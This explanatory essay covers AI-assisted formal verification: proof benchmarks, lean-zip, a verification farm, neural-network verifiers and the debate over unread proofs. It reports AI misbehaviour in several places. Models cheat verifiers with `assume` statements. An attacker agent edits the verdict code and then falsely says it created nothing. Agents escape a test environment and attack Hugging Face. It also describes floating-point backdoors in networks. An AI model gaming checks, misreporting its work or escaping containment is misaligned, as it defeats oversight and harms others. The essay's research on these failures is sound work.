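The easier tests supply both the program and the specification. DafnyBench takes verified Dafny programs and deletes hints that the verifier needs, which a model must then restore. According to the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best score rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% with newer models. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7%.

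VeriContest is a harder benchmark of 1,007 competitive-programming problems in Rust, with expert-reviewed specifications. In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote a proof that Verus accepted on the first attempt for only 13.95% of the problems. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had translated the code and specifications into Lean (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours, for $1,792.

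One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The program repeatedly removes the last digit of one number and attaches it to the end of another. Starting from 123, the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), then (1, 32) and finally (0, 321). To prove that the loop works, the model used the invariant that finishing the reversal from the current pair always gives the same answer. It wrote the proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in two minutes. The benchmark's own Verus proof uses nearly the same invariant, but the model had not seen it.

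The May and October results are not directly comparable because GPT-5.5 had one attempt, while Opus 5.5 could submit each proof up to 40 times and test drafts between submissions. But 71% of Opus 5.5's proofs passed on the first submission. The team also reran the benchmark's Verus test on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and Opus 5.5 failed on only one. Cheaper models can prove most of the theorems. In a second run, GPT-6 Luna proved 1,146 and Opus 5.5 proved the rest.

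Whole projects are harder than single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing both code and proofs for 43 Lean projects based on real software. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, finished 27 of them within the 90 minutes allowed for each. It proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but the rest often needed invariants that connect several parts of a project. Newer models would probably do better.

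### How can a verified program still be wrong?

Some programs pass verification because the model cheats. Dafny's `assume` statement makes the verifier accept any claim without proof, even a contradiction. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on implementing 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. A second model rejected solutions that used such tricks or a simpler algorithm than the one requested. This check lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny from 55.8% to 40.3%, and GPT-5.3 Codex's in Lean from 23.4% to 11.7%. Using a simpler algorithm is the less serious fault, because the program may be slow but still gives correct answers.

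To guard against cheating, Ye and colleagues copied only the agent's permitted edits into a fresh project, rejected extra axioms and screened for other tricks. The grader rejected GPT-5.5's work for cheating on about 2% of all specifications, or 14% of those the model failed to complete.

A larger problem is specifications that require almost nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating Dafny programs. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so they made no claim about what the function returns. For those programs, Dafny checked only other properties, such as termination. The 99.1% figure alone is therefore misleading. The model was not cheating, since the example in its prompt had no postcondition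 either.

A postcondition can also be too weak. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition only requires a result of zero or more. A function that always returns 0 would pass verification, even though the right answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires every program to have a postcondition linked to a separate specification. On two benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests.

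For everyday software, someone has to work out the specification from a vague request. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for 500 real issues in Python projects. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires every point to lie within the plot's bounds and each side of the bounds to touch a point. Without the second condition, a program could meet the specification by drawing a tiny histogram inside enormous bounds.

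Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of these issues on its own and 95.1% when given the correct formal specification. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour. About a quarter of the patches that passed every test were still wrong in some case.

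Specifications usually leave out speed as well. *AxDafny* reports translating 52 verified solutions to medium-difficulty competition problems into Python and running them on the original tests. Only six passed, while 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory.

The VeriContest result also has a gap, because Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate every specification for their tool. They confirmed 658 of the 1,007 restatements by running them on the benchmark's test cases, and found no errors in another 211 that they reviewed or otherwise checked. The remaining 138 had neither kind of check.

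### What happened when an agent attacked lean-zip?

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation of the widely used zlib compression software, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems covers a round trip. For any data smaller than one gigabyte, and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

The theorem shows that compression loses no data. By itself, it does not guarantee that the compressed data is smaller, since a compressor and decompressor that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. It also does not cover files that lean-zip did not create, which are the kind an attacker would send.

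*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes how a Claude agent attacked the code in April 2026. The theorems and documentation were removed first, in case the agent gave up when it learned that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing more than 105 million runs, and wrote 48 attack files by hand.

It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own Lean code. This is limited evidence that the proofs prevented such errors, because Lean manages memory automatically and guards array access, so even an unverified Lean program should have few memory errors. The agent gave much of the credit to Lean's type system.

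The agent did find a memory error in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes, using arithmetic that wraps around at 2⁶⁴. If a file listed n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came to 23, and the program then tried to read a huge amount of data into 23 bytes of space. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this, and every version of Lean 4 at the time had the fault.

It also found a way to crash lean-zip through its archive reader, which opens ZIP files and has no theorems. The archive reader used the size stated in a file without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory. The ordinary `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the stated size with the real one.

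### How does Philipp's verification farm work?

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, designed a process that does not rely on agents being honest or careful. In this "verification farm", agents write programs that check certificates from SAT, SMT and answer-set solvers. (An answer-set solver finds sets of facts that fit a list of rules, and can look for the one that minimizes a given quantity.) Most of the agents use Claude Opus 5.5. A person decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but nobody reads the code or the proofs.

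Before agents implement a specification, the human reviewer checks whether it has the intended meaning, and other agents search for counterexamples. The farm then blocks the implementing agents from changing the specification file. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can only report the problem.

Agents write two checkers for nearly every certificate format. Isabelle generates one from definitions that the agents have proved correct. The other is a faster Rust program that the agents verify with Verus. Separate agents write the two, but those writing the Rust version read the Isabelle version first, so the checkers are not fully independent.

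Each program comes with a trust manifest, a list of everything in it that users still have to trust. The list includes the code that reads input and prints the verdict, and any claim the agents assumed without proof. A separate tool compares the manifest with the program and reports any difference.

Verus relies on Z3, so without further checks the farm would depend on one of the solvers it is meant to check. Philipp therefore had the farm certify Z3's answers to the queries Verus sent while verifying 20 Rust packages. The farm also used translation validation to check the last step in producing each query. All 3,726 queries passed, and checking them took about as long as Verus's verification.

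But 3,533 of these queries, about 95%, came from the farm's own three checkers. The rest came from small examples, some of which an agent had written to help plan the certificate format. The result shows that the farm can check its own tools, but Philipp warns that it does not predict how well the method would cover other Verus code.

We also still have to trust the earlier steps of Verus, and Philipp knows of three bugs in them that let Verus accept a false claim. The farm would certify the resulting queries, because Verus makes the mistake before it generates the query and Z3 then answers that query correctly.

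### Why were the agents' own tests not enough?

To validate Verus's translation, the agents had to define the meaning of its internal language. Agents that had not written the definition reviewed it six times, and it failed four of those reviews. The agents' own validator had reported full success every time. In the fourth review, a reviewer got the farm to certify a false result by using a name that two of the farm's programs read differently.

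Philipp also made small changes to the code to see whether the tests or the verification would fail. Of 18 changes to a parser that had no second version to compare it with, 15 passed the agents' tests, including three that could have led the parser to approve false results. One of those three confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". A checker also still passed verification after a change that made it print "verified" for every proof it rejected, because its own correctness proof covered the checking but not the printed answer.

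A red-team test then measured how well the farm resisted attempts to get false results approved. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The ordinary programs that enforce the farm's rules had six gaps, which Philipp fixed. The fixes stopped the same attacks when they were repeated, but a new attack could still succeed, especially because the enforcement programs run under the same user account as the agents. In an earlier trial, an agent playing the attacker changed the code that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing.

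### What bugs did the new checkers expose?

The farm also found errors in tools that other people use. The proof checker drat-trim reads numbers with a leading zero in base eight, so it reads 010 as 8 instead of 10. It therefore treated a formula in which variable 8 is true and variable 010 is false as contradictory, and accepted a proof that the formula has no solution. Its companion lrat-check accepted a final step with no supporting evidence, and another checker, lrat-trim, accepted a proof that used a clause of the form "x or not x" as evidence.

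Among the solvers, clasp reported that a problem with two solutions had none, and in another case it reported an answer as optimal when a better one existed. Z3 gave wrong "unsatisfiable" answers about finite sets and, with two non-default settings, about integer division. Boolector and an older version of Bitwuzla mixed up variables with the same name.

Philipp reported most of these errors on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's developers had fixed both errors in clasp, and Z3's developers had closed three reports, two of them with a fix. Drat-trim's developers had not replied.

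An attempt to verify a checker for Linux exposed more bugs. Linux lets users load small programs into its operating-system kernel if they pass an automatic safety check, but the check rejects some safe programs. For example, a program that writes u bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then at most 800 − u bytes after them can never write past the end. But the check tracks the two numbers separately. Each could be as large as 800, so the check rejects the program because it might reach byte 1,600.

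A research extension called BCF lets users supply a solver's proof that such a program is safe. The operating-system kernel checks the proof with about 5,000 lines of unverified C. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports 13 bugs in this checker. The checker accepted some proof steps without checking them, used unsound rules, and sometimes accessed memory incorrectly.

One unsound rule treats y·a < x·a as equivalent to y < x when a is positive. This holds for ordinary whole numbers but not for signed 8-bit numbers, which wrap around above 127. With y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the product 64 · 2 becomes −128, which is less than 0, although 64 is not. Cai and colleagues found the mistake when they could not prove the rule. They then used the rule to build a short false proof, which BCF's checker accepts regardless of what the program does.

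Their replacement, Keel, has a Lean proof that it accepts only correct proofs, uses memory safely, and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. It is also 1.3 times as fast overall. The researchers chose the design and the theorems, and Claude and Gemini 4 Argon helped write the checker and its proofs. One of the proofs is 52,398 lines long. Users still have to trust the part of Linux that generates the statements to be proved, the models of C and of Linux's functions, and the C compiler.

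### Can one person verify everything from an application to a chip?

Jason Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, spent five weeks directing Claude agents through ordinary consumer subscriptions. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports that the agents produced a compiler, a small multitasking system and a processor design, as well as more than 320,000 lines of Lean mathematics. Hickey read none of the proofs. The agents also restated results in simpler terms and proved in Lean that the simpler versions follow from the originals. A simplified statement can therefore omit part of the original result, but it can't claim more than the agents proved.

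Only part of the chip came from artifacts that Lean's kernel had checked. The first design Hickey submitted for manufacture had 902 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Of these, 288 (31.9%) came from checked artifacts, and agents wrote the hardware code for the other 614 directly. Hickey doesn't give this breakdown for the revised design, which has 1,468 flip-flops, but in a map of its layout, 12.9% of the logic cells trace back to checked artifacts.

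The Lean proofs cover the steps from the specification to the generated hardware code. SAT-based tools then check that the circuit matches that code, because no general tool can import this kind of code into Lean. The manufacturer expects to deliver the chip in May 2027, so nobody has tested a physical chip yet.

Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the project's records. Lean's kernel makes that likely. The agents also logged errors they had caught, numbered up to 256, many of which the kernel could not have detected. For example, when the project repeated a measurement of the cost of verification, the result changed by a factor of 52, and Hickey withdrew the figure the same day.

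The project also took a lot of human attention. During a closely recorded period of 117 hours near the end, including nights, Hickey was engaged for at least 37 hours.

### What did people read, and who found the errors?

| Project | What people read or decided | What users still trust besides the proof assistant | Who or what found the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | Not reported | Lean's compiler and runtime, and the archive reader | A Claude agent with fuzzers |
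| Philipp's farm | About 5,100 lines of specifications, including the Rust versions | Part of Verus, compilers, parsers and output code | Reviewing agents, comparisons between checkers, and deliberately planted defects |
| Keel | The design and the theorems | Part of Linux, the models of C and of Linux's functions, and the C compiler | Failed proofs, fuzzing and an AI audit of the old checker |
| Hickey's chip | Statements and designs | SAT-based tools and hardware code written by agents | Lean's kernel and other agents |

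In the farm, reading about 5,100 lines replaced reading some 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. But the farm's users also have to trust nearly 10,000 lines of parsers, output code and enforcement tools that no person has read. Several of the faults were in this code, just as lean-zip's faults were in its runtime and archive reader. These cases support leaving proofs unread much more than they support leaving unproved code unread.

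In most cases, a different agent or a different method revealed the errors. Philipp suggests using models from different families for the two agents in each pair, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

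## What can be proved about an AI system itself?

Proving that an AI system behaves well is a separate task from verifying the programs it writes. The system's behaviour comes from a neural network, a long series of simple calculations that use millions or billions of numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters, and nobody chooses them individually.

As Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, tests can show that an AI system is unsafe but can't establish that it is safe, because safety is a claim about every possible input. A proof can cover every input at once, but someone first has to write down what it should prove.

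### What would the theorem say?

A sorting program has an obvious specification: the output must contain the same items as the input, in order. An image classifier has no such specification, because nobody can define which grids of pixels show a cat. Engineers therefore train a network on examples instead of programming the answer. Defining an honest or harmless answer from a chatbot is even harder.

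A few networks have inputs simple enough for a direct specification. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid hitting another. Each network takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft, so engineers can specify, for example, that it must not output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

For images, researchers usually prove local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular picture don't change its class. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a formal definition. Let f_c(x) be the network's score for class c on picture x, and let y be the class with the highest score. The network is robust at x within distance ε if

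f_y(x′) ≥ f_c(x′) for every other class c and every x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε.

The definition doesn't require y to be the right class, so a network that labels every picture a cat counts as perfectly robust. It also covers only pictures nearly identical to x, which normally excludes a new photograph of the same cat.

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in an image's brightness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt to find one. Small networks have to recognise questions such as whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model turns paraphrases of each question into lists of 30 numbers, and the network must give the same answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains those lists. Verifiers proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and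 found counterexamples in the other 662. But a box can contain points that match no sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody thought of can fall outside it.

### How do interval bounds work?

The simplest way to prove robustness is to calculate an interval for every number in the network. For example, a network might have two inputs and two units in each layer. Each layer takes two numbers, a and b, computes a + b and a − b, and replaces any negative result with 0, a step called ReLU. The network chooses class A if the first output is larger and class B if the second is.

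Let the input be (2, 1) and ε be 0.1. Then a lies between 1.9 and 2.1, and b between 0.9 and 1.1.

1. In the first layer, the sum lies between 2.8 and 3.2 and the difference between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. In the second layer, adding these intervals gives 3.6 to 4.4, and subtracting them gives 1.6 to 2.4.

A's lowest possible score is 3.6 and B's highest is 2.4, so a two-layer network is robust at this input.

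The intervals are wider than necessary. The first number in the second layer is (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a, which lies between 3.8 and 4.2. To reach 4.4, b would have to be 1.1 in the sum and 0.9 in the difference. Interval arithmetic allows this because it doesn't record that both numbers depend on the same b. The error grows with each further pair of layers:

| Layers | A's true range | A's interval | B's true range | B's interval | Proved robust? |
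|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8–4.2 | 3.6–4.4 | 1.8–2.2 | 1.6–2.4 | Yes |
| 4 | 7.6–8.4 | 6.4–9.6 | 3.6–4.4 | 2.4–5.6 | Yes |
| 6 | 15.2–16.8 | 9.6–22.4 | 7.2–8.8 | 1.6–14.4 | No |

The six-layer network is also robust, but its intervals overlap, so the proof fails.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines zonotopes, which keep track of the inputs that different values share. The method writes a as 2 + 0.1e and b as 1 + 0.1g, where e and g each range from −1 to 1. The first layer gives 3 + 0.1e + 0.1g and 1 + 0.1e − 0.1g. When the second layer adds them, g cancels and leaves 4 + 0.2e, which gives the true range of 3.8 to 4.2. In this example, the method stays exact at every depth.

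Calculating bounds becomes inexact when a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative. A verifier can then use a looser bound that covers both possibilities, or split the problem into two cases. Splitting is exact, but 50 such units can produce 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵. The best tools therefore calculate bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose.

### What could verifiers prove in 2026?

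The annual competition's main track had 3,373 problems in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives its results on four sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Problems settled | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about the advice | All 186 (139 proofs) | Limit of 116 seconds |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Robustness | 123 of 200 (all proofs) | Limit of 100 seconds |
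| An image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Robustness | 177 of 200 (139 proofs) | Limit of 100 seconds |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Robustness | All 18 (all proofs) | 9–26 seconds for 15, about 18 minutes for each of the others |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but its layers are simpler to bound, and some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformer problems allow every colour value to change by 1/255 of its range, and the easy ones had already been removed.

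Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One such network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classifies 83.5% of test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of all test pictures, the verifier α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stays correct when each pixel value changes by up to 2/255 of its full range. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 classifies 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove that 35.5% stay correct under changes of that size.

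### Can a verifier be wrong?

One result from the competition shows how hard it can be to tell whether a verifier is sound. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. The benchmark's creators had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples, so a program that always answered "robust" would have got the same score as ACT. ACT may have a better method, but results on this benchmark can't confirm that. ACT also received ten penalties for incorrect results on other benchmarks.

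Some benchmarks have answers known in advance. One turns 100 small SAT formulas into networks, each of which can produce a certain output only if its formula has a solution. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples that the usual searches rarely find. On its 60 problems, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one. A tool can be penalized for either a false proof or an invalid counterexample.

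The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties in the main track. Its developers created it with Claude Code in two months.

Even so, as with SAT and SMT solvers, only a certificate can confirm a particular answer. The verifier Marabou can produce a tree of ReLU cases, with Farkas multipliers that refute each final case. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the claim is that ReLU(x) − x never exceeds 1. The certificate assumes that it does and considers two cases:

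- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x, so the assumption becomes 0 > 1.
- If x < 0, then ReLU(x) = 0, so the assumption becomes −x > 1. Adding x ≥ −1 gives 0 > 0.

A checker has to check the sums and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. Researchers have written a checker for Marabou's certificates in the proof assistant Imandra and proved it correct. The competition doesn't yet require certificates, and Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a long-term goal.

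A certificate that assumes exact arithmetic can be wrong about the network people run, because computers round numbers. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0 because it can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. Szász and colleagues took a network that recognises handwritten digits, added a unit that computes such a sum, and used the unit's output to trigger a backdoor. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All ten verifier setups they tested missed a backdoor of this type.

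Another backdoor depended on the order in which the computer added numbers. On one graphics processor, the network got 0.11% of images right when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together. Six of the ten setups missed this backdoor.

These networks were built as attacks, but rounding can also invalidate claims about ordinary networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that refuted a verifier's robustness claims about an existing network.

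A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding intervals outwards. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a tool that does this, though only on CPUs, and users can turn it off for speed. Outward rounding keeps the verifier's results valid for the network as computed in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues argue that to cover the deployed network as well, the verifier must match that network's precision, rounding and order of operations, which is possible only if these are fixed.

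### Does a proof require understanding the network?

Proving the 18 properties of VGG16 did not require understanding how it recognises objects, but those proofs cover small regions around chosen pictures. A proof about a network's overall accuracy has to cover far more inputs, and understanding how the network works can make that proof much shorter.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies proofs of accuracy for small transformers that find the largest of K numbers. One way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every input, which means about 16.8 million inputs when K = 4 and there are 64 possible numbers. A shorter proof can use the model's mechanism, which is to give the most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. The proof can then check the attention for only 4,096 pairs of numbers and check the copying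 separately.

The shorter proof guarantees a lower accuracy than the model has, because the explanation is only approximate. The proof must assume the worst about each part the explanation leaves out, and these worst cases add up even if they could never occur together, as in the interval example. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. They identify the accumulation of such errors as a main obstacle to proofs about larger models.

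*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to grade explanations of a network with the method. A researcher turns an explanation into a program that reads the network's parameters and returns a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. A good explanation gives a high minimum with little computation.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related idea to GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. Researchers often work out what part of a model does by studying a single input. This method proves bounds on how an attention layer behaves for all inputs close to a given one. For the first layer, this takes about a second per sample. The bounds don't cover the text the model generates.

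This evidence comes from small models and single layers, but it suggests that proof can't simply replace understanding. Without an explanation of how the model works, a proof about its overall behaviour may be too long to compute or guarantee too little to be useful. An AI system might find the explanation itself, and a checker could then confirm the guarantee even if no person understood the explanation.

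### Could developers prove that an AI system is safe?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a much broader guarantee. It needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must then produce a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Developers would have to provide such evidence for systems above some level of risk or capability. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach.

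One benchmark in the 2026 competition resembles this proposal on a very small scale. It tests whether a network that controls a simulated drone keeps it stable. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. But the world model is itself a small neural network, trained to approximate the drone's motion. The proofs are about that approximation, and a real drone may behave differently.

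Critics doubt that anyone can specify harm for a general-purpose assistant. The same chemistry answer may help a student or a poisoner, and its effect depends on what the reader does next. A rule strict enough to block every answer that could be used for harm would also block many useful ones.

The world model is just as difficult. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The environment's tests had relied on the assumption that its package registry was only a way to download software, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim argue that a safety proof based on the same assumption would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

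Supporters of guaranteed safety reply that developers don't need a model of the whole world. Developers can start with limited tasks, such as running a power grid, and use cautious models that allow for every outcome they can't rule out. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Developers can also monitor the system and hand control to a simpler backup if events depart from the model.

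An untrusted AI system can propose a plan along with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small program can check the proof before anyone carries out the plan. This avoids the difficulty of verifying a huge network, but the proof still depends on a model of the world and a definition of harm.

These replies are most convincing for machines with well-understood physics and a short list of unacceptable outcomes, and much weaker for an assistant that acts mainly by influencing people. Kang and Kim recommend that developers design the systems that contain AI agents so that those systems can be proved safe before deployment. This goal is more manageable because much of such a system is ordinary software, but the proof must still cover every route by which an agent could escape.

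## What must people still understand?

A checker can confirm that a proof follows the rules, but people have long disagreed about whether that is enough. In 1979, before any large program had been verified, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis published the best-known attack on unread proofs, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They predicted that program verification was "bound to fail" because nobody would read the proofs.

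### Belief as a social process

De Millo and colleagues describe a proof as a message. A mathematician who finds a proof explains it to colleagues at a blackboard. If they are interested, a draft circulates and referees read it. Other mathematicians then restate the argument in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other fields. Each successful use gives people another reason to believe the theorem.

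A proof about a program is long but shallow, so nobody explains it to a friend or borrows an idea from it. De Millo and colleagues concluded that people could either believe such a proof blindly or not believe it at all.

Their critics answered in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of letters to the same journal. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote that a program without an argument for its correctness is only a conjecture, however well it does in tests. Another defender of verification compared verifiers to compilers. Nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces, because programmers trust the compiler.

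Trust in a kernel is partly social, since many people use it, some read its code, and others attack it or write competing versions. De Millo and colleagues described much the same process for theorems, but here it applies to one short program instead of every long proof. They also predicted that a verifier would never print "VERIFIED" for a real system, but researchers have since verified CompCert and seL4.

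The social process sometimes fails too. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, by Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, describes a 1970 theorem about complex functions that mathematicians accepted for about half a century, although a key step in its proof was false. A proof checker would have rejected that step. Several papers adapted the faulty method to prove new results. The theorem is now an open question again, as are some later results that relied on it.

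One objection from 1979 has held up better. People's needs are informal and a specification is formal, so no proof can show that the specification captures those needs. The letter-writer who defended verifiers agreed, and added that specifications usually contain more bugs than programs do.

### Tymoczko and Fetzer

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. A computer checked more than a thousand cases that no person could go through by hand. Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it. He argued that mathematicians who accepted Appel and Haken's proof would be relying partly on an experiment, the running of a machine.

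Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko that surveyability concerns how people check a proof, not whether it is one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians who rely on a long hand calculation already trust that somebody did it correctly. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-color theorem in Rocq, then called Coq, so people who accepted the theorem no longer had to trust a program written only for this problem. They still had to trust that Rocq's kernel had run correctly on a physical machine. Tymoczko was right that this belief is empirical, but it rests on far more evidence than a single run of a special-purpose program.

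James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that a proof can show that an algorithm has some property, but no deduction from axioms can guarantee what a running program will do, because a running program is a physical process. Ten researchers wrote to the journal to attack both the article and the decision to publish it.

The logician Jon Barwise replied more usefully that the same gap exists wherever people apply mathematics to the world. An engineer's calculations for a bridge describe a model of it, and the engineer needs other evidence that the steel behaves like the model. Few people who work on verification would now dispute Fetzer's main point, and Spectre is a good example of it. Proofs are still useful, because a theorem about a model lets engineers concentrate their tests on whether the model is right.

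### The Fields medallists' declaration

The dispute returned to mathematics in September 2026, when twenty-five Fields Medalists signed a declaration, which Tao published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argued that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had a new idea. Mathematicians then discussed and simplified it until, ideally, it could go into a textbook. The signatories fear that AI companies, which use the problems as benchmarks, will produce solutions faster than anyone can discuss and simplify them.

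In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, objects that mathematicians have different goals. Some mainly want understanding and solve problems to get it. Others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so.

Gowers does agree that people learn from working on a problem, even if they fail. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by listing the cubes and taking differences:

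- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- differences of those: 12, 18, 24
- and again: 6, 6

He noticed that for nth powers the process always ends in a constant, n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This did not prove the theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials when he studied them later. A child can still try the same thing when a checked proof exists, but may be less motivated to.

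After OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers in October, DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three who wrote the 1979 paper, argued in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that a machine-checked proof nobody can read conveys a single bit, "verified" or "not verified". They propose that a company with an important result send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it and take questions.

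They also use Euler's formula to show what people gain by arguing over proofs. For a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is supposed to be 2, as it is for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2). But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hole sealed inside it gives 4. Mathematicians needed about a century to work out which solids the theorem should cover. A formal proof for all solids would have failed on these cases, so a checker could have exposed the problem sooner, but people would still have had to decide what the definition should be.

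The "single bit" is an exaggeration, because a stored proof contains a complete argument, from which a person or a model can try to extract the main idea. Formalising a proof can also teach people something. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a difficult theorem of his. Six months later, with the hardest part done, he wrote that the project had helped him understand why the argument succeeds. But people wrote that formalisation and discussed it with him as they worked. When agents do the same work unattended, nobody learns anything unless they study the result afterwards.

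### Does checking free people to think?

Supporters of formal proof expect it to leave more time for ideas. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, quotes de Bruijn, who said in 1991 that referees could stop worrying about correctness and "concentrate on whether the paper is interesting and new". Bernstein found the extra work manageable even without today's AI. Formalising the proofs took a few weeks for each of four papers, while everything else in them took about a year in total.

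The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck". Mathematicians can't check every result they need, so they tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. With a formal proof, they can also build on a stranger's work. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich adds that Lean would also certify a trivial fact like 17 + 18 = 35, so people still have to judge what is interesting.

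In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully understood. The other respondent, M. Levent Doğan, blames universities and journals for rewarding output long before AI arrived. If that continues, authors may use the time they save to write more papers. Referees could then spend less time on each paper and still have no more time to think.

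Much of this disagreement is about different uses of a proof. An engineer who wants to know whether an optimisation preserves a program's meaning may need only the answer, while a mathematician often wants to know why a result is true. In Bayer and colleagues' article, the Fields medallist Efim Zelmanov writes that if a computer approved a proof but he saw no big ideas in it, he would probably keep thinking about the problem.

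AI can also help explain why a theorem is true. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) reports using it to understand mathematical ideas better. This use is fairly safe once a checker has confirmed the theorem, because a mistake in the explanation may mislead the reader but does not make the theorem false.

### Changing a verified program

Software changes often, and De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think that verifying a modified program would be easier than verifying the original, even if only one line had changed. The defender of verifiers replied that most of the old proof would survive, and that the change in the proof would be bigger than the change in the program, "but not that much bigger".

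The seL4 team's experience falls between these two predictions. Repairing the proof after adding reply capabilities took roughly a tenth of the work that had gone into the original proof, not counting general tools. But repair could still take several times as long as the programming.

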